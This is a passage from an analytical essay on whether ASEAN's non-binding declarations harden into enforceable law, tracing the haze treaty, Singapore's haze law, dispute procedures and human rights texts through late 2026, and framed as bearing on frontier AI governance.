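# Do non-binding regional guidelines become enforceable? Evidence from ASEAN and other regional bodies, and what it means for frontier AI

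## What it means for a guideline to become binding, and how ASEAN makes commitments

Regional organisations often first respond to a shared problem with a non-binding declaration, guide or action plan, in which governments promise to cooperate and leave any legal duties for later. Some of these texts become treaties, and some of those treaties are backed by a court or penalties. How often this happens, and why, now matters for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) because much of what governments have agreed about it internationally is voluntary.

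The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) was founded in 1967 and has had eleven members since Timor-Leste joined in October 2025. Its members' trade commitments differ in whether they are legally binding and whether governments use the procedures for enforcing them. In 2007 ASEAN's leaders adopted a blueprint for an economic community, which contains detailed plans but no legal duties. Two years later their governments signed the ASEAN Trade in Goods Agreement, which is a treaty, so a member that breaks it breaks international law. Yet no member has ever taken another through ASEAN's own procedure for economic disputes. ASEAN's members also belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), where a panel can rule that a country has broken the rules and the winner may withdraw trade concessions of equal value. They have brought cases against one another at the WTO.

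### Soft, binding, enforceable

Lawyers call texts like the blueprint soft law, meaning written commitments that states or firms adopt without legal obligation. A text is binding if it creates a legal duty for those who consented to it, usually through a treaty or a statute. It is enforceable if it is binding and a body can find breaches and impose consequences for them. Hardening is the process by which a voluntary text becomes binding and is then enforced.

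*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes legal strength as a matter of degree along three dimensions. Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds states, making their conduct under it subject to the general rules of international law. Precision is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation is how much authority states give third parties to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes about it.

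Each of these can be high while the others are low. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security in Europe, was moderately precise, but its signatories ruled out registering it with the United Nations as a treaty. The parties to the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water accepted a binding, fairly exact duty but gave almost no authority to anyone else. The WTO's agreement on intellectual property is high on all three.

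A text can also change along one dimension at a time. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was a binding treaty, but it consisted mostly of general exhortations. The Montreal Protocol added precise, detailed rules two years later, and its parties then created a procedure for dealing with states that did not comply.

Precision matters more in international law than in domestic law. A national legislature can forbid careless driving and leave the courts to decide, case by case, what counts as careless. Abbott and colleagues point out that when no court can interpret a vague international rule, the states it is meant to restrain usually interpret it themselves. Drafters can also build discretion into the duty itself. The UN climate convention obliges its parties to act on greenhouse gases, but only after considering their own national priorities and circumstances, which makes the duty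 quite hard to breach.

Five questions turn these ideas into a test that works equally well for a smoke treaty and a data protection law:

1. Is the text legally binding?
2. Is it in force for the states whose conduct matters most?
3. Is the duty precise enough that a state could break it?
4. Can a third party rule on a breach?
5. Has a breach ever cost anyone anything?

Three of these questions restate obligation, precision and delegation. The question about force is needed because a treaty binds only the states that have joined it. ASEAN's treaty on smoke haze was law for other members for more than ten years before Indonesia, where most of the fires burn, ratified it. The question about cost covers something Abbott and colleagues deliberately left out of their scale, which measures the properties of rules and not whether anyone obeys them. A definition that included obedience would make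 it impossible to ask whether harder law produces more of it. A cost can be a fine, lost trade, another lost benefit, or a seat left empty at a meeting.

### From signature to force

A government first signs a treaty to show that it accepts the text and intends to join. Signing alone rarely obliges it to carry out the treaty, but in the meantime it must not defeat the treaty's purpose. Ratification is the domestic step by which the state agrees to be bound. Depending on the country, this can require a cabinet decision, a parliamentary vote or new legislation. The government then deposits a document with the treaty's official keeper, usually the Secretary-General of ASEAN for ASEAN treaties. The treaty binds the states that have ratified it from the date it enters into force. Its final clauses set the condition for entry into force, often a minimum number of ratifications.

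That clause can make a large difference, as ASEAN's rules for economic disputes show. ASEAN's 2004 protocol took effect on the day ten governments signed it. Its replacement, ASEAN's *Protocol on Enhanced Dispute Settlement Mechanism* (2019), could take effect only when all ten members had reported that their internal procedures were complete. Thailand reported within six months of the signing in December 2019, but the protocol did not take effect until Indonesia, the last member, reported on 20 June 2022. A separate protocol on disputes about ASEAN's founding treaty took even longer. Governments adopted it in Hanoi in April 2010, Indonesia's president issued a regulation on it in 2014, and it came into force in 2017.

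Part of such a delay is ordinary queueing, since a treaty competes with other business before a ministry or parliament, usually with no deadline. Part of it can be reluctance, because a government that dislikes a treaty can sign it for the goodwill and then delay ratifying it. Requiring every member to ratify lets the slowest government hold up the rest, while a lower threshold may bring the treaty into force without the state whose conduct prompted it. Until it enters into force, a signed treaty is legally closer to a declaration than its form suggests. *Soft Law* (Thuerer, 2009) places treaties not yet in force in the same category as codes of conduct and programmes of action.

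### Titles are a poor guide

An ASEAN instrument's title does not reliably show whether it is binding. In *The Instruments of Governance of ASEAN*, Abdul Aziz and Dehousse tried to list everything members had adopted from 1967 to 2012. They counted almost 700 instruments, about 300 of them among members only, under more than thirty titles from "agenda of action" to "work programme". Agreements, conventions, protocols and treaties usually created legal duties, while resolutions usually did not. Memoranda of understanding varied, and ministerial understandings tended to be political commitments before 1998 and legal ones afterwards.

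A text is binding under international law if the parties intended to be legally bound by it. Evidence of that intent comes from the wording, any clauses on ratification and entry into force, and whether the parties register the text with the United Nations.

Applying treaty law in this way, Abdul Aziz and Dehousse identified 141 legal instruments. About 40 per cent of them had the formal marks of law but scored low on obligation, so they differed little in substance from political texts. Some political texts contained more detailed commitments than the treaties. ASEAN governments have also hardened political commitments directly, by adopting roadmaps as political plans and later writing them wholesale into legal instruments.

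Mahaseth and Subramaniam (2021), in *Binding or Non-Binding*, blame much of ASEAN's weakness on the inconsistent names of its instruments and ask for official definitions. Clearer names would certainly help anyone trying to find out what the law is, since Abdul Aziz and Dehousse could not find a significant number of texts and often could not tell whether one was in force. But the 40 per cent figure suggests that the names are a symptom of the weakness, because governments that wanted weak commitments wrote them even into plainly legal instruments.

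### How ASEAN decides

Those choices reflect the ASEAN Way, which combines consensus, non-interference in members' affairs, and quiet diplomacy rather than legal argument. Members set aside what divides them and adopt what all can accept. Huck (2020), in *Informal International Law-Making in the ASEAN*, traces the approach to how different the members are. They include one-party socialist states, a Malay Muslim monarchy, parliamentary systems on the British model and presidential republics, and after colonial rule and the Cold War they are wary of outside control. ASEAN therefore has no body with regulatory power, which is its clearest difference from the European Union. By Abdul Aziz and Dehousse's count, ASEAN has been making more law, and firmer law, since the late 1980s, contrary to the common view that it avoids law altogether, though it has remained consistently reluctant to involve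 judges.

The leaders wrote these habits into law with ASEAN's *Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (2007). They signed it in November 2007, and it took effect in December 2008, after all ten members at the time had ratified it. It gave ASEAN legal personality, the capacity to act in law as an organisation, and it requires members to pass any domestic legislation they need to comply. Some of its principles can conflict. Article 2 requires members to adhere to the rule of law, democracy and constitutional government, but also forbids them to interfere in one another's internal affairs, so a government that accuses another of undemocratic conduct can itself be accused of interfering. The democratic principles are also loose enough that the region's one-party states could sign them.

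Under Article 20 of the ASEAN Charter, members decide by consultation and consensus. If they cannot agree, the ASEAN Summit, the meeting of heads of government, may choose how to make that decision. Serious breaches of the Charter also go to the Summit. Article 20 sets no separate voting rule for breaches and does not exclude the accused member, so by default the leaders judge a breach by consensus and the accused member takes part. The Charter also has no procedure for suspending or expelling a member. Some, including Khalik (2026) in *Why ASEAN Charter needs urgent reform*, think it is time to change the Charter. An amendment, however, needs consensus at the Summit and then ratification by every member, including any it could be used against.

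No independent body makes up for this. The Secretariat in Jakarta is small. Its Secretary-General can monitor, report and, if the parties ask, mediate, but the Charter gives the office no power to bring a case against a member. Members pay for the Secretariat in equal shares, so Laos contributes as much as Singapore, which probably keeps the budget near what the poorest members will accept. *Moving Away from the "ASEAN Way" Approach* (Lee, 2022) lists better staffing and support for the Secretariat among the reforms that ASEAN's dispute system needs.

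The main concession to members who want to move faster is ASEAN Minus X, under which those that are ready carry out a commitment first and the others follow later. The Charter allows it only for economic commitments, and only where there is a consensus to use it. A slower member can therefore delay carrying out a commitment it has already accepted, but the other members cannot use the formula to adopt a commitment over its objection. The Charter has no equivalent for security or human rights.

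### The procedures nobody uses

On paper, ASEAN has several ways to settle disputes. If an ASEAN text has its own dispute procedure, that procedure applies. Disputes that do not concern an ASEAN text, such as border disputes, fall under the 1976 Treaty of Amity and Cooperation, which provides for a High Council of ministers. Economic agreements without their own procedure fall under the 2019 protocol, whose annex lists 105 of them. The 2010 protocol covers much of the rest, and unresolved disputes go to the Summit.

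The High Council has never met. Him's *In Search of Effective and Peaceful ASEAN Dispute Settlement Mechanisms* explains that it can convene only if all the disputing parties agree, and that it then decides by consensus. When Cambodia and Thailand fought along their border in July 2025, Malaysia, which held ASEAN's rotating chair, brought them to a ceasefire agreement at talks it organised with the United States, with China taking part. Him considers such flexibility the main strength of ASEAN's arrangements, and these improvised talks were more useful than a council that never meets. The answer to the fourth question is still no, because the talks did not produce a ruling on whether either side had broken the treaty.

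The economic procedure is a stricter test, because it was designed to resemble a court. Members created it through a protocol in 1996 and rewrote it in 2004 and 2019. The current version provides for panels, appellate review, rules of conduct and a fund. Sim (2020), in *ASEAN Further Enhances Its Dispute Settlement Mechanism*, reported that no one had ever used the procedure and attributed this to procedural and structural flaws and bureaucratic inertia. Hongvichit (2025), in *Dispute Settlement in ASEAN*, found it still unused five years later, with the new protocol already in force.

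ASEAN's dispute procedures can sit unused because members follow the rules or because they don't trust the procedures. The WTO record helps to distinguish these explanations. The Centre for International Law at the National University of Singapore examined three WTO cases involving ASEAN members and concluded that they are willing to have third parties settle regional economic disputes. So members have had trade disputes worth litigating, but they have litigated them outside ASEAN. The Charter leaves them free to do so, and Lee's proposed remedy includes limiting that choice of forum. One of the Secretariat's few supervisory tasks is to monitor whether members comply with the findings of ASEAN's dispute procedures, but the High Council and the economic panels have produced no findings to monitor.

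ASEAN has nonetheless penalized one member for ignoring a voluntary commitment. In April 2021, two months after Myanmar's army seized power, ASEAN's leaders agreed with the army's commander on the Five-Point Consensus, a peace plan that began with an end to the violence. The army did not carry it out. That October Brunei, then ASEAN's chair, announced that there was no consensus to invite a political representative from Myanmar to the coming summits. The consensus rule, which normally protects members, worked against one in this case. The penalty was political and open to bargaining, and no third party set it.

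In July 2026 the foreign ministers were still working out how to measure compliance. Cepeda (2026) reported in *ASEAN weighs benchmarks to bolster Myanmar peace plan* that they had agreed to develop benchmarks and consider a longer-term envoy, with the proposals going to the leaders in November. CNA's *ASEAN keeps Myanmar restrictions but opens path to political return* (2026) reported that the leaders kept the restrictions at that summit, opened a way back for Myanmar and appeared to endorse individual members' own dealings with it.

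## Haze: from action plan to treaty to the fires of 2026

In most dry seasons, smoke from burning land in Southeast Asia, which people in the region call haze, crosses a border. Most of the fires are in Indonesia, on Sumatra and in Kalimantan (the Indonesian part of Borneo), where fire is the cheapest way to clear land for oil palm or timber. Much of the soil there is peat, which can smoulder for weeks once drained for planting. The fires tend to be worst in El Niño years, when warm water in the Pacific delays the rains. Singapore and Malaysia are closest and get most of the smoke, but it also reaches Brunei, Thailand and the Philippines.

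To address haze, ASEAN's members went from a general declaration to a voluntary plan and then to a treaty, and Singapore added a national law with fines. Haze is therefore a good case for testing whether making a text binding is enough to change what governments and companies do.

### Twelve years from accord to treaty

In 1990, ASEAN's environment ministers adopted the Kuala Lumpur Accord on Environment and Development, a general statement that created no legal duties. Haze was already an old problem. The Great Fire of Borneo in 1982 and 1983 had affected 3.2 million hectares, an area slightly larger than Belgium. Governments responded separately. Indonesia set up a fire task force in 1985 and a national fire programme in 1992, and Singapore adopted an air quality index. In *ASEAN's Adaptive Institutional Responses to Transboundary Haze Pollution*, Ryu and Lee (2026) date regional cooperation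 from the heavy haze of 1994, which led to the ASEAN Cooperation Plan on Transboundary Pollution in 1995.

The 1995 plan encouraged members to stop clearing land by fire, to warn one another early and to share information. It had no deadlines, reporting duties or monitoring, so each government decided what, if anything, to do. A technical task force coordinated the most affected countries but had little capacity to act. Most practical cooperation was still bilateral, between Indonesia and either Malaysia or Singapore.

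The fires of 1997 came two years later. They damaged health, air travel and tourism in Malaysia and Singapore during the Asian financial crisis, and critics blamed Indonesia's weak enforcement and the fires' links to commercial forestry. That December ASEAN adopted the Regional Haze Action Plan, which was still voluntary but much more exact. It set deadlines for national plans, gave each country a contact point and introduced a system for rating fire danger. It also had Malaysia lead on prevention, Indonesia on mitigation and Singapore on monitoring.

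In Abbott and colleagues' terms, precision increased in 1997 but obligation did not. Obligation increased on 10 June 2002, when all ten countries then in ASEAN signed the ASEAN Agreement on Transboundary Haze Pollution in Kuala Lumpur. Delegation did not increase then and has not since.

### What the treaty requires

The treaty is meant to prevent and monitor haze that crosses borders. Each party must take measures against fires that could cause it, including laws and programmes that promote zero burning. It must respond promptly when an affected neighbour asks for information or consultations. Parties must also designate a competent authority and a focal point (Article 6), set up a national monitoring centre and share data on smoke and fire-prone areas (Articles 7 and 8), and prepare strategies for prevention and response (Articles 9 to 11). Article 5 provides for a regional centre to pool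 the data and coordinate help, and Article 20 creates a fund.

Breaches of some of these duties are easier to prove than others. A government that never designates a focal point has plainly failed to do what it promised, but one that passes a law against burning and barely applies it is much harder to fault, because the treaty requires governments to take measures without setting any limit on hectares burned, fires detected or air pollution. Europe's convention on acid rain also began in general terms, and its parties later made it precise through protocols. The haze treaty allows for protocols too, but its parties have not adopted any.

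Other parties to the treaty can send firefighters or aircraft to a country with fires only if that country requests them or accepts an offer, and it directs their work on its territory. This is a normal rule, since few states would let foreign crews in uninvited, but it means that the government whose fires cause the haze can refuse help in putting them out.

Article 27 of the haze treaty (ASEAN, 2002) requires the parties to settle disputes about the treaty's meaning, application or observance amicably, by consultation or negotiation. The treaty does not provide for a panel, as ASEAN's rules on economic disputes do, and it has no sanctions.

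### Why Indonesia joined last

The treaty needed six ratifications to take effect, and Indonesia's did not have to be one of them. Singapore, Brunei and Malaysia, all affected by the smoke, ratified it on 14 January, 23 January and 18 February 2003. Myanmar, Vietnam and Thailand followed by late September, and the treaty took effect on 25 November 2003. Laos joined in 2005, Cambodia in 2006 and the Philippines in 2010. Indonesia's parliament approved ratification in September 2014, and the government deposited the ratification on 20 January 2015.

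Under Article 29 the treaty bound Indonesia from the sixtieth day after that, in late March 2015. For more than eleven years, the other members owed one another a duty to prevent smoke that came mostly from a country with no such duty. Requiring all ten ratifications, as ASEAN's 2019 protocol on economic disputes did, would probably have been worse, because the treaty would have bound nobody until 2015.

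Much of the delay came from Indonesian domestic politics. Ryu and Lee link it to economic interests and lobbying, particularly in the palm oil and forestry sectors. Fire saves plantation companies money, while the smoke harms everyone downwind, including many Indonesians. The companies are easier to organise than the millions of people who breathe the smoke, so their greater influence on ratification is not surprising. Jakarta also shares authority over land with local governments, whose politicians often put short-term economic gains ahead of environmental rules. Even after ratifying, the national government would need those local governments to carry out the treaty.

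The neighbours' interests were mixed too, because the countries that suffer from the haze are also home to some of the businesses that may be causing it. According to Ryu and Lee, Malaysia avoided legal confrontation with Indonesia partly because of its economic ties to Indonesia's plantations. Some of the companies Singapore has investigated over fires are based in Singapore.

Indonesia's twelve-year delay in joining a treaty with no sanctions is still a little puzzling. Perhaps Indonesian officials expected neighbours and campaigners at home to cite the legal duty against them. Staying out may also have given Indonesia some leverage, because the regional centre was going to be in Riau, on Sumatra, and could not open without Indonesia's participation. Either way, Indonesia evidently saw some disadvantage in joining, which is evidence against the idea that states will join any treaty as long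 as nobody can enforce it.

### After ratification

Within months of becoming bound by the treaty, Indonesia had its worst fires since 1997. The World Bank estimated that the 2015 fires cost the country about US$16 billion, or 1.9 per cent of its GDP. According to World Bank figures cited by Ryu and Lee, the next severe season, in 2019, cost Indonesia about US$5.2 billion, or 0.5 per cent of GDP, and caused respiratory problems for more than 900,000 people. Twelve Indonesian airports halted operations, and schools closed in Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore.

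These disasters do not prove that ratification made no difference. Ryu and Lee trace how the institutions developed but do not estimate the effect on burning. A simple comparison of the years before and after 2015 would be misleading, because rainfall explains much of the year-to-year variation and 2015 was a strong El Niño year. Indonesia also took domestic measures after the 2015 fires, including a new agency to restore drained peatland, and it might have taken them without the treaty. A better test would use rainfall to predict how much land should have burned each year and check whether actual burning fell below the prediction after March 2015, though it still would not separate the treaty's effect from that of the domestic measures. Any effect was too small to prevent severe fires in dry years.

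Ratification helped ASEAN's planning. In 2016 the parties adopted a roadmap to make the region haze-free by 2020, with indicators and a timetable. The 2019 fires came a year before the deadline. No government faced a penalty for missing the target, and in August 2023 the parties adopted a second roadmap, which runs to 2030.

Much of the cooperation on haze began before Indonesia ratified the treaty. The parties launched a peatland programme in 2003, formed a panel of 29 experts in 2005, and adopted operating procedures for fire prevention and control in 2006. A steering committee of ministers from Brunei, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also began in 2006, so Indonesia was helping to oversee haze cooperation eight years before it ratified. This makes it harder to attribute later cooperation to ratification alone.

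The haze fund had little money. In 2007 the parties set a target of US$500,000, and by 2015 the fund held US$350,000. Indonesia's fire losses in 2019 were roughly ten thousand times the target. ASEAN has since introduced an investment framework meant to attract about US$1.5 billion by 2030 for peatland restoration and better land management, mostly from outside donors and investors.

### Singapore's law against foreign fires

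Singapore did not rely on the treaty alone. After a severe haze crisis in 2013 caused widespread public anger, its parliament passed the Transboundary Haze Pollution Act in August 2014, shortly before Indonesia's parliament approved the treaty. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister who introduced the bill, blamed companies that burned forests to maximise short-term profits (MSE, 2014). Eco-Business' *Parliament passes transboundary haze pollution bill* reported that he also called the bill "not a silver bullet".

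The Act is extraterritorial, meaning it applies to conduct in other countries. It makes companies and other entities liable if they cause or condone fires abroad that pollute Singapore's air. Proving this would normally require evidence from burned land in Indonesia, so the Act relies on presumptions. If satellite and weather data show smoke from a fire moving towards Singapore during a haze episode, the court presumes that the fire contributed to the haze. If maps show that a company owns or occupies the burning land, the court presumes that the company is responsible. The company can try to disprove either presumption.

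*Errant firms face $20m fine, blocked financial services under proposed changes* (Hamzah and Begum, 2026) describes how the Act worked until November 2026. The authorities could use it once air quality in any part of Singapore had stayed in the unhealthy range for at least 24 hours. Companies faced fines of up to S$100,000 a day, capped at S$2 million, which a company fined at the maximum rate would reach after twenty days. A company could avoid liability by showing that a natural disaster or an act of war was the sole cause, that an individual had acted without its knowledge, or that it had taken reasonable steps to prevent and fight the fires.

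The law's air quality threshold excluded milder episodes. Early in 2026, peat fires in the Malaysian state of Johor sent haze to Singapore, and a member of parliament asked whether the government would investigate any companies. Grace Fu, the environment minister, replied that the pollution index had peaked at 69, well within the moderate range and too low to warrant an investigation (Fu, 2026, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Transboundary Haze*).

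Singapore has used the Act twice, in 2015 and 2026, but had not fined anyone by 4 November 2026. This is partly because investigators depended largely on companies' willingness to give them information, and partly because officials had to serve legal documents physically, which made it difficult to start proceedings against companies overseas.

The Act does not, strictly speaking, enforce the treaty, because the treaty binds governments and the Act applies to companies and other entities. A Singapore court could convict and fine a plantation company for a fire on its land without deciding whether Indonesia had broken the treaty, and even if Indonesia had carried it out faithfully. But the Act does provide a court that can rule on the facts and a penalty, both of which the treaty lacks. Its weakness is that the evidence, and often the company, is in another country.

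### The fires of 2026

Singapore's members of parliament expected severe haze in the second half of 2026. When one asked what the government was doing about it, Fu (2026) pointed to existing cooperation and to a new environmental memorandum with Indonesia that covers cross-border pollution (*Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Haze Prevention Efforts*, 4 August).

By 24 August Malaysia's prime minister and the Sultan of Brunei were planning to raise the haze through ASEAN, as Tanamal (2026) reported in *Malaysia, Brunei to raise cross-border haze issue at ASEAN*. In early September Malaysia, among the countries hit hardest, called on ASEAN to revisit the treaty, according to Yusof (2026) in *Southeast Asia haze*. Experts quoted in CNA's *Malaysia wants ASEAN to rethink its haze pact* (2026) thought the 2030 haze-free goal would be hard to reach without stronger enforcement and accountability.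 Indonesia Tribune's *Transboundary Haze* (2026) reported that Indonesia's foreign ministry emphasised cooperation with neighbouring countries and said it was watching the dry weather.

By October these were Indonesia's most intense fires in eleven years. Malaysia closed schools in several states. Singapore's air quality reached unhealthy levels in early September and very unhealthy levels in several areas on 16 October. It did not return to the good-to-moderate range until the night of 25 October.

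Singapore offered civilian help for Indonesia's firefighters and operational support for cloud seeding, in which aircraft release particles to encourage rain. CNA's *Singapore to push for stronger action against haze as 2027 ASEAN chair* (2026) reported that Indonesia declined the firefighting offer in October. The treaty's consent rule allowed it to refuse.

It is unclear whether foreign crews would have made much difference. Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Hasan, had discussed the fires with his Indonesian counterpart. In AsiaOne's *ASEAN to discuss tackling transboundary haze ahead of summit, Malaysia says* (2026), he said firefighters were struggling with poor visibility, difficult access and conditions unsuitable for cloud seeding. He also complained that ASEAN's mechanisms for natural disasters such as floods did not cover haze. The haze treaty has its own assistance procedure,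 but the centre that should coordinate it was not yet operating.

Southeast Asian governments then disagreed less about the centre than about the treaty. On 3 November Fu told parliament that Singapore would ratify the agreement to set up the centre. The next day Antara News' *Indonesia pushes haze coordination center ratification at ASEAN Summit* (2026) reported that Indonesia's foreign ministry would raise ratification at the November summit in Manila. At the foreign ministers' meeting there on 14 November, Mohamad proposed closer scientific cooperation and a Sustainable Haze Fund, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks stronger Asean haze response, sustainable funding* (2026). The Star's *Asean FMs urge speedy operationalisation of transboundary haze control hub* (2026) reported that the ministers wanted the centre to start work sooner.

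The leaders also discussed business activity linked to the fires, according to an interview with ASEAN's Secretary-General summarised in EconoTimes' *ASEAN Leaders Discuss Business Activity Linked to Fire-Related Haze* (2026). Singapore had already promised to tell other members what it intended to do about the companies responsible. This emphasis on companies was new for ASEAN, whose haze instruments are mainly about governments, but a discussion among leaders creates no duty for any company.

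### The centre that does not yet exist

In the 2002 treaty, ASEAN's members agreed to set up a regional haze centre. Indonesia's delay in ratifying the treaty held up the centre, and in the meantime the ASEAN Secretariat coordinated without dedicated resources. In October 2015 the parties endorsed Indonesia's intention to host the centre. The first roadmap planned for it to be established in 2016 and fully operational in 2018. Indonesia's president gave it a "soft launch" in 2023, but the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam were then reluctant to sign the founding agreement. Ryu and Lee suggest this was partly because those countries suffer less from the haze.

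Governments signed the agreement on 27 May 2025. Like the 2002 treaty, it takes effect on the sixtieth day after the sixth ratification. On 3 November 2026 Singapore had not yet deposited its ratification but planned to do so "in the next few days", according to *Singapore to ratify Asean haze coordination centre agreement* (See, 2026). Malaysia was still calling for ratification on 14 November, and on 17 November EconoTimes described the sixth deposit as still to come. The agreement therefore cannot enter into force before mid-January 2027, more than 24 years after members first agreed to create a centre.

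Even then, the centre will have limited powers. Under the agreement ASEAN members signed, national authorities act first to put out fires. A national authority that has declared an emergency may ask the centre for help. The centre will collect data from national monitoring centres, keep lists of experts, equipment and donors, pass on requests for help, and coordinate assistance. Its money will come from the haze fund, voluntary contributions and donors. Any dispute about the agreement goes to consultation or negotiation.

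Two clauses limit what the centre could do about a government that tolerates burning. It must work within the laws of the member states, and it may not release information it receives from a government, including embarrassing data from a national monitoring centre, without that government's written permission. The centre would not have changed what happened in October, since Indonesia could still have turned down Singapore's offer. It could be useful for arranging help more quickly when both sides want it, but it will not be able to supervise anyone.

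### Singapore raises the penalties

Singapore's parliament changed its haze law on 4 November 2026, the day after Fu announced the ratification. The government used an urgent procedure that allows debate and a vote in one sitting, because it feared losing evidence in its current investigations. It had sent legal notices to ten Singapore-based companies and appointed a specialist panel to investigate their links to the fires.

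The changes address difficulties that investigators had met. The authorities can now choose an outside assessor and order a suspected company to appoint them. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to S$20 million, ten times the old maximum. The company pays for the assessor, according to Eco-Business' *Singapore eyes tenfold haze fines, supplier and bank curbs*. Officials can serve documents by email or by publishing a notice. Courts can hear cases against people abroad, and officials can arrest people in Singapore to secure their cooperation. Singapore can also act before smoke reaches it. The government designed the bill to cover the 2026 fires as well as later ones.

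Companies linked to haze also face curbs on their business dealings, according to CNA's *As it happened* (2026). These curbs could matter more than a fine to a company that needs Singapore's banks and customers. Unlike a fine on a foreign company, they work through businesses that Singapore can regulate directly. The bill passed unanimously after about six hours of debate, according to CNA's *Enhanced haze law 'not a silver bullet', international cooperation remains crucial* (2026). Fu called the law "not a silver bullet", the same phrase Balakrishnan had used about the original bill twelve years earlier.

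### Failed treaty or flexible arrangement?

Critics point out that the treaty has no means of enforcement, that Indonesia joined last despite mattering most, and that severe fires followed in 2015, 2019 and 2026. The treaty may have improved meetings and data, but smoke still reached people in Singapore and Malaysia.

Ryu and Lee defend ASEAN's approach. They classify the 1995 plan as low institutionalisation and the 1997 plan and the treaty as medium. High institutionalisation would mean a central authority with enforcement powers, which ASEAN has never had for haze. They borrow from economics the idea of transaction costs, the costs of negotiating, monitoring and enforcing an arrangement. They argue that strict central enforcement was not feasible in a region where governments guard their sovereignty, so members chose a looser arrangement that each could join at its own pace, which made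 participation slow and uneven but kept everyone involved.

Some of the evidence fits. Indonesia worked with its neighbours on the steering committee long before it ratified, and all ten original signatories eventually joined. By November 2026 Indonesia, once the holdout, was urging others to ratify the agreement on the centre. In 2002 it might have refused to sign a treaty with penalties.

But I think this defence proves too little, for two reasons.

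Ryu and Lee describe each stage as the best available response to conditions at the time. If whatever ASEAN did is treated as the best it could have done, no outcome could count against their theory. They also judge the arrangement mainly by the institutions it produced, but the treaty's stated aim is to prevent haze.

Singapore's Act is also evidence that stricter measures need not have wrecked cooperation. It exposed companies operating in Indonesia to fines, yet Indonesia ratified the treaty weeks later, and the two countries signed their environmental memorandum in 2026 while the Act was in force. This is only one case, and Singapore had not yet fined any company under the Act. A law that led to fines might cause more friction.

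The disagreement comes down to whether Indonesia would ever have accepted a stricter treaty. If not, the alternative was no treaty, and this one looks modestly useful by comparison. If the pressure after the 1997 or 2015 fires could have won something more, such as a duty to publish maps of who holds which land, then the loose design was a real loss. We can't know which is true, but the current proposals raise the same issue. Malaysia wants to revisit the treaty, while Ong and Mahmood (2026), in *ASEAN has the tools to tackle the haze crisis*, argue that ASEAN does not need a new one. They are right that the treaty already contains a duty to prevent fires, but it has no way to hold a government to that duty, and adding one would require Indonesia's agreement.

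### The five questions

The answers differ between the voluntary plan, the two treaties and Singapore's law.

| | 1997 action plan | 2002 treaty | Agreement on the centre | Singapore's Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it legally binding? | No | Yes, on states | Only once in force | Yes, on companies and other entities |
| Is it in force for those who matter most? | Not applicable | Yes, for Indonesia since March 2015 | No, as of mid-November 2026 | Yes, but companies abroad are hard to reach |
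| Is the duty precise enough to break? | Partly, through its deadlines | On procedure, yes; on burning, barely | Partly; most of the duties fall on the centre and its host | Yes |
| Can a third party rule on a breach? | No | No | No | Yes, a Singapore court |
| Has a breach cost anyone anything? | No | No | No | No fines by 4 November 2026 |

The fires have cost Indonesia billions of dollars, but it would have lost that money even without a treaty, so those losses do not count as a cost of breaking one.

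## Human rights: one binding convention among many declarations

Human rights abuses rarely give a neighbouring government the kind of reason to demand rules that smoke from Sumatra gives Singapore. Most of the people a government mistreats live inside its own borders, where ASEAN's principle of non-interference applies most strongly. ASEAN's members have still adopted many human rights texts since 2004, but nearly all are declarations. The main exception is a 2015 convention against human trafficking, which came from ASEAN's work on crime, not from its human rights commission.

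### A commission that answers to governments

ASEAN's members set up the ASEAN Intergovernmental Commission on Human Rights (AICHR) in 2009. Each government appoints one representative, who answers to that government. The Commission decides by consensus, so any government can block a statement about its own conduct. ASEAN's foreign ministers approve the Commission's work plans and receive its yearly reports.

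AICHR mostly holds meetings and training. In the year to June 2026 it met five times and ran 26 activities, including a youth debate in Phnom Penh and a course on drug policy and health, according to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026). It has no investigative powers, no means of enforcement and no secretariat of its own (Wilt, 2025). Entwistle writes in *Young Southeast Asians Are Slowly Nudging ASEAN Toward Change* that it said little or nothing about the 2014 coup in Thailand, Myanmar's mass expulsion of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, or Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte's "war on drugs".

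The Commission receives complaints but has no power to rule on them. Vinothaa (2025) reported that it had handled them informally and opaquely, and that Edmund Bon, Malaysia's representative and the chair for 2025, promised the first formal system for receiving and following up complaints. In November 2025 the Commission adopted guidelines on the messages it receives, which it describes as a procedural tool for streamlining its communication with outsiders. Three months later, members were still discussing how to handle such messages. Reliable replies would help people who write in, but the Commission still could not order a government to do anything.

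### The 2012 Declaration and its qualifications

The Commission drafted the non-binding ASEAN Human Rights Declaration, which ASEAN's leaders adopted in Phnom Penh in November 2012. It covers familiar rights such as freedom of religion, expression and peaceful assembly, as well as rights to development and to a "safe, clean and sustainable environment".

Critics object mainly to the clauses that qualify these rights. Wilt notes that the Declaration balances rights against duties, national security and local culture. According to Entwistle, many scholars and campaigners think the Declaration falls below basic international standards, partly because it includes ASEAN's principles of sovereignty and non-interference. AICHR's current *Five-Year Work Plan 2026-2030* (2025) takes the same approach and commits the Commission to promoting human rights "bearing in mind national and regional particularities"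 and the balance between rights and responsibilities.

Human rights treaties commonly let governments limit rights, for example by restricting a protest for public safety, but in Europe a court can decide whether the restriction was necessary. ASEAN has no such court, so each government judges its own restrictions. When its leaders adopted the ASEAN Human Rights Declaration, they also promised in a separate statement to apply it in line with the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. That answers some of the criticism, but the statement is not binding either.

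### Two issues that began alike

ASEAN first addressed trafficking as a crime problem, through a declaration on transnational crime in 1997 and a plan of action in 1999. It then adopted a declaration on trafficking in 2004, guidelines for police and prosecutors in 2007, and a joint statement by its leaders in 2011. On 21 November 2015 the leaders signed the ASEAN Convention against Trafficking in Persons, Especially Women and Children.

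The convention needed six ratifications to take effect. Cambodia and Singapore ratified it first, on 25 January 2016, and the Philippines was sixth, on 6 February 2017, according to ASEAN's list of ratifications. The convention took effect in those six countries on 8 March 2017. All ten countries then in ASEAN had joined by April 2020, less than five years after the signing, compared with more than twelve years for the haze treaty.

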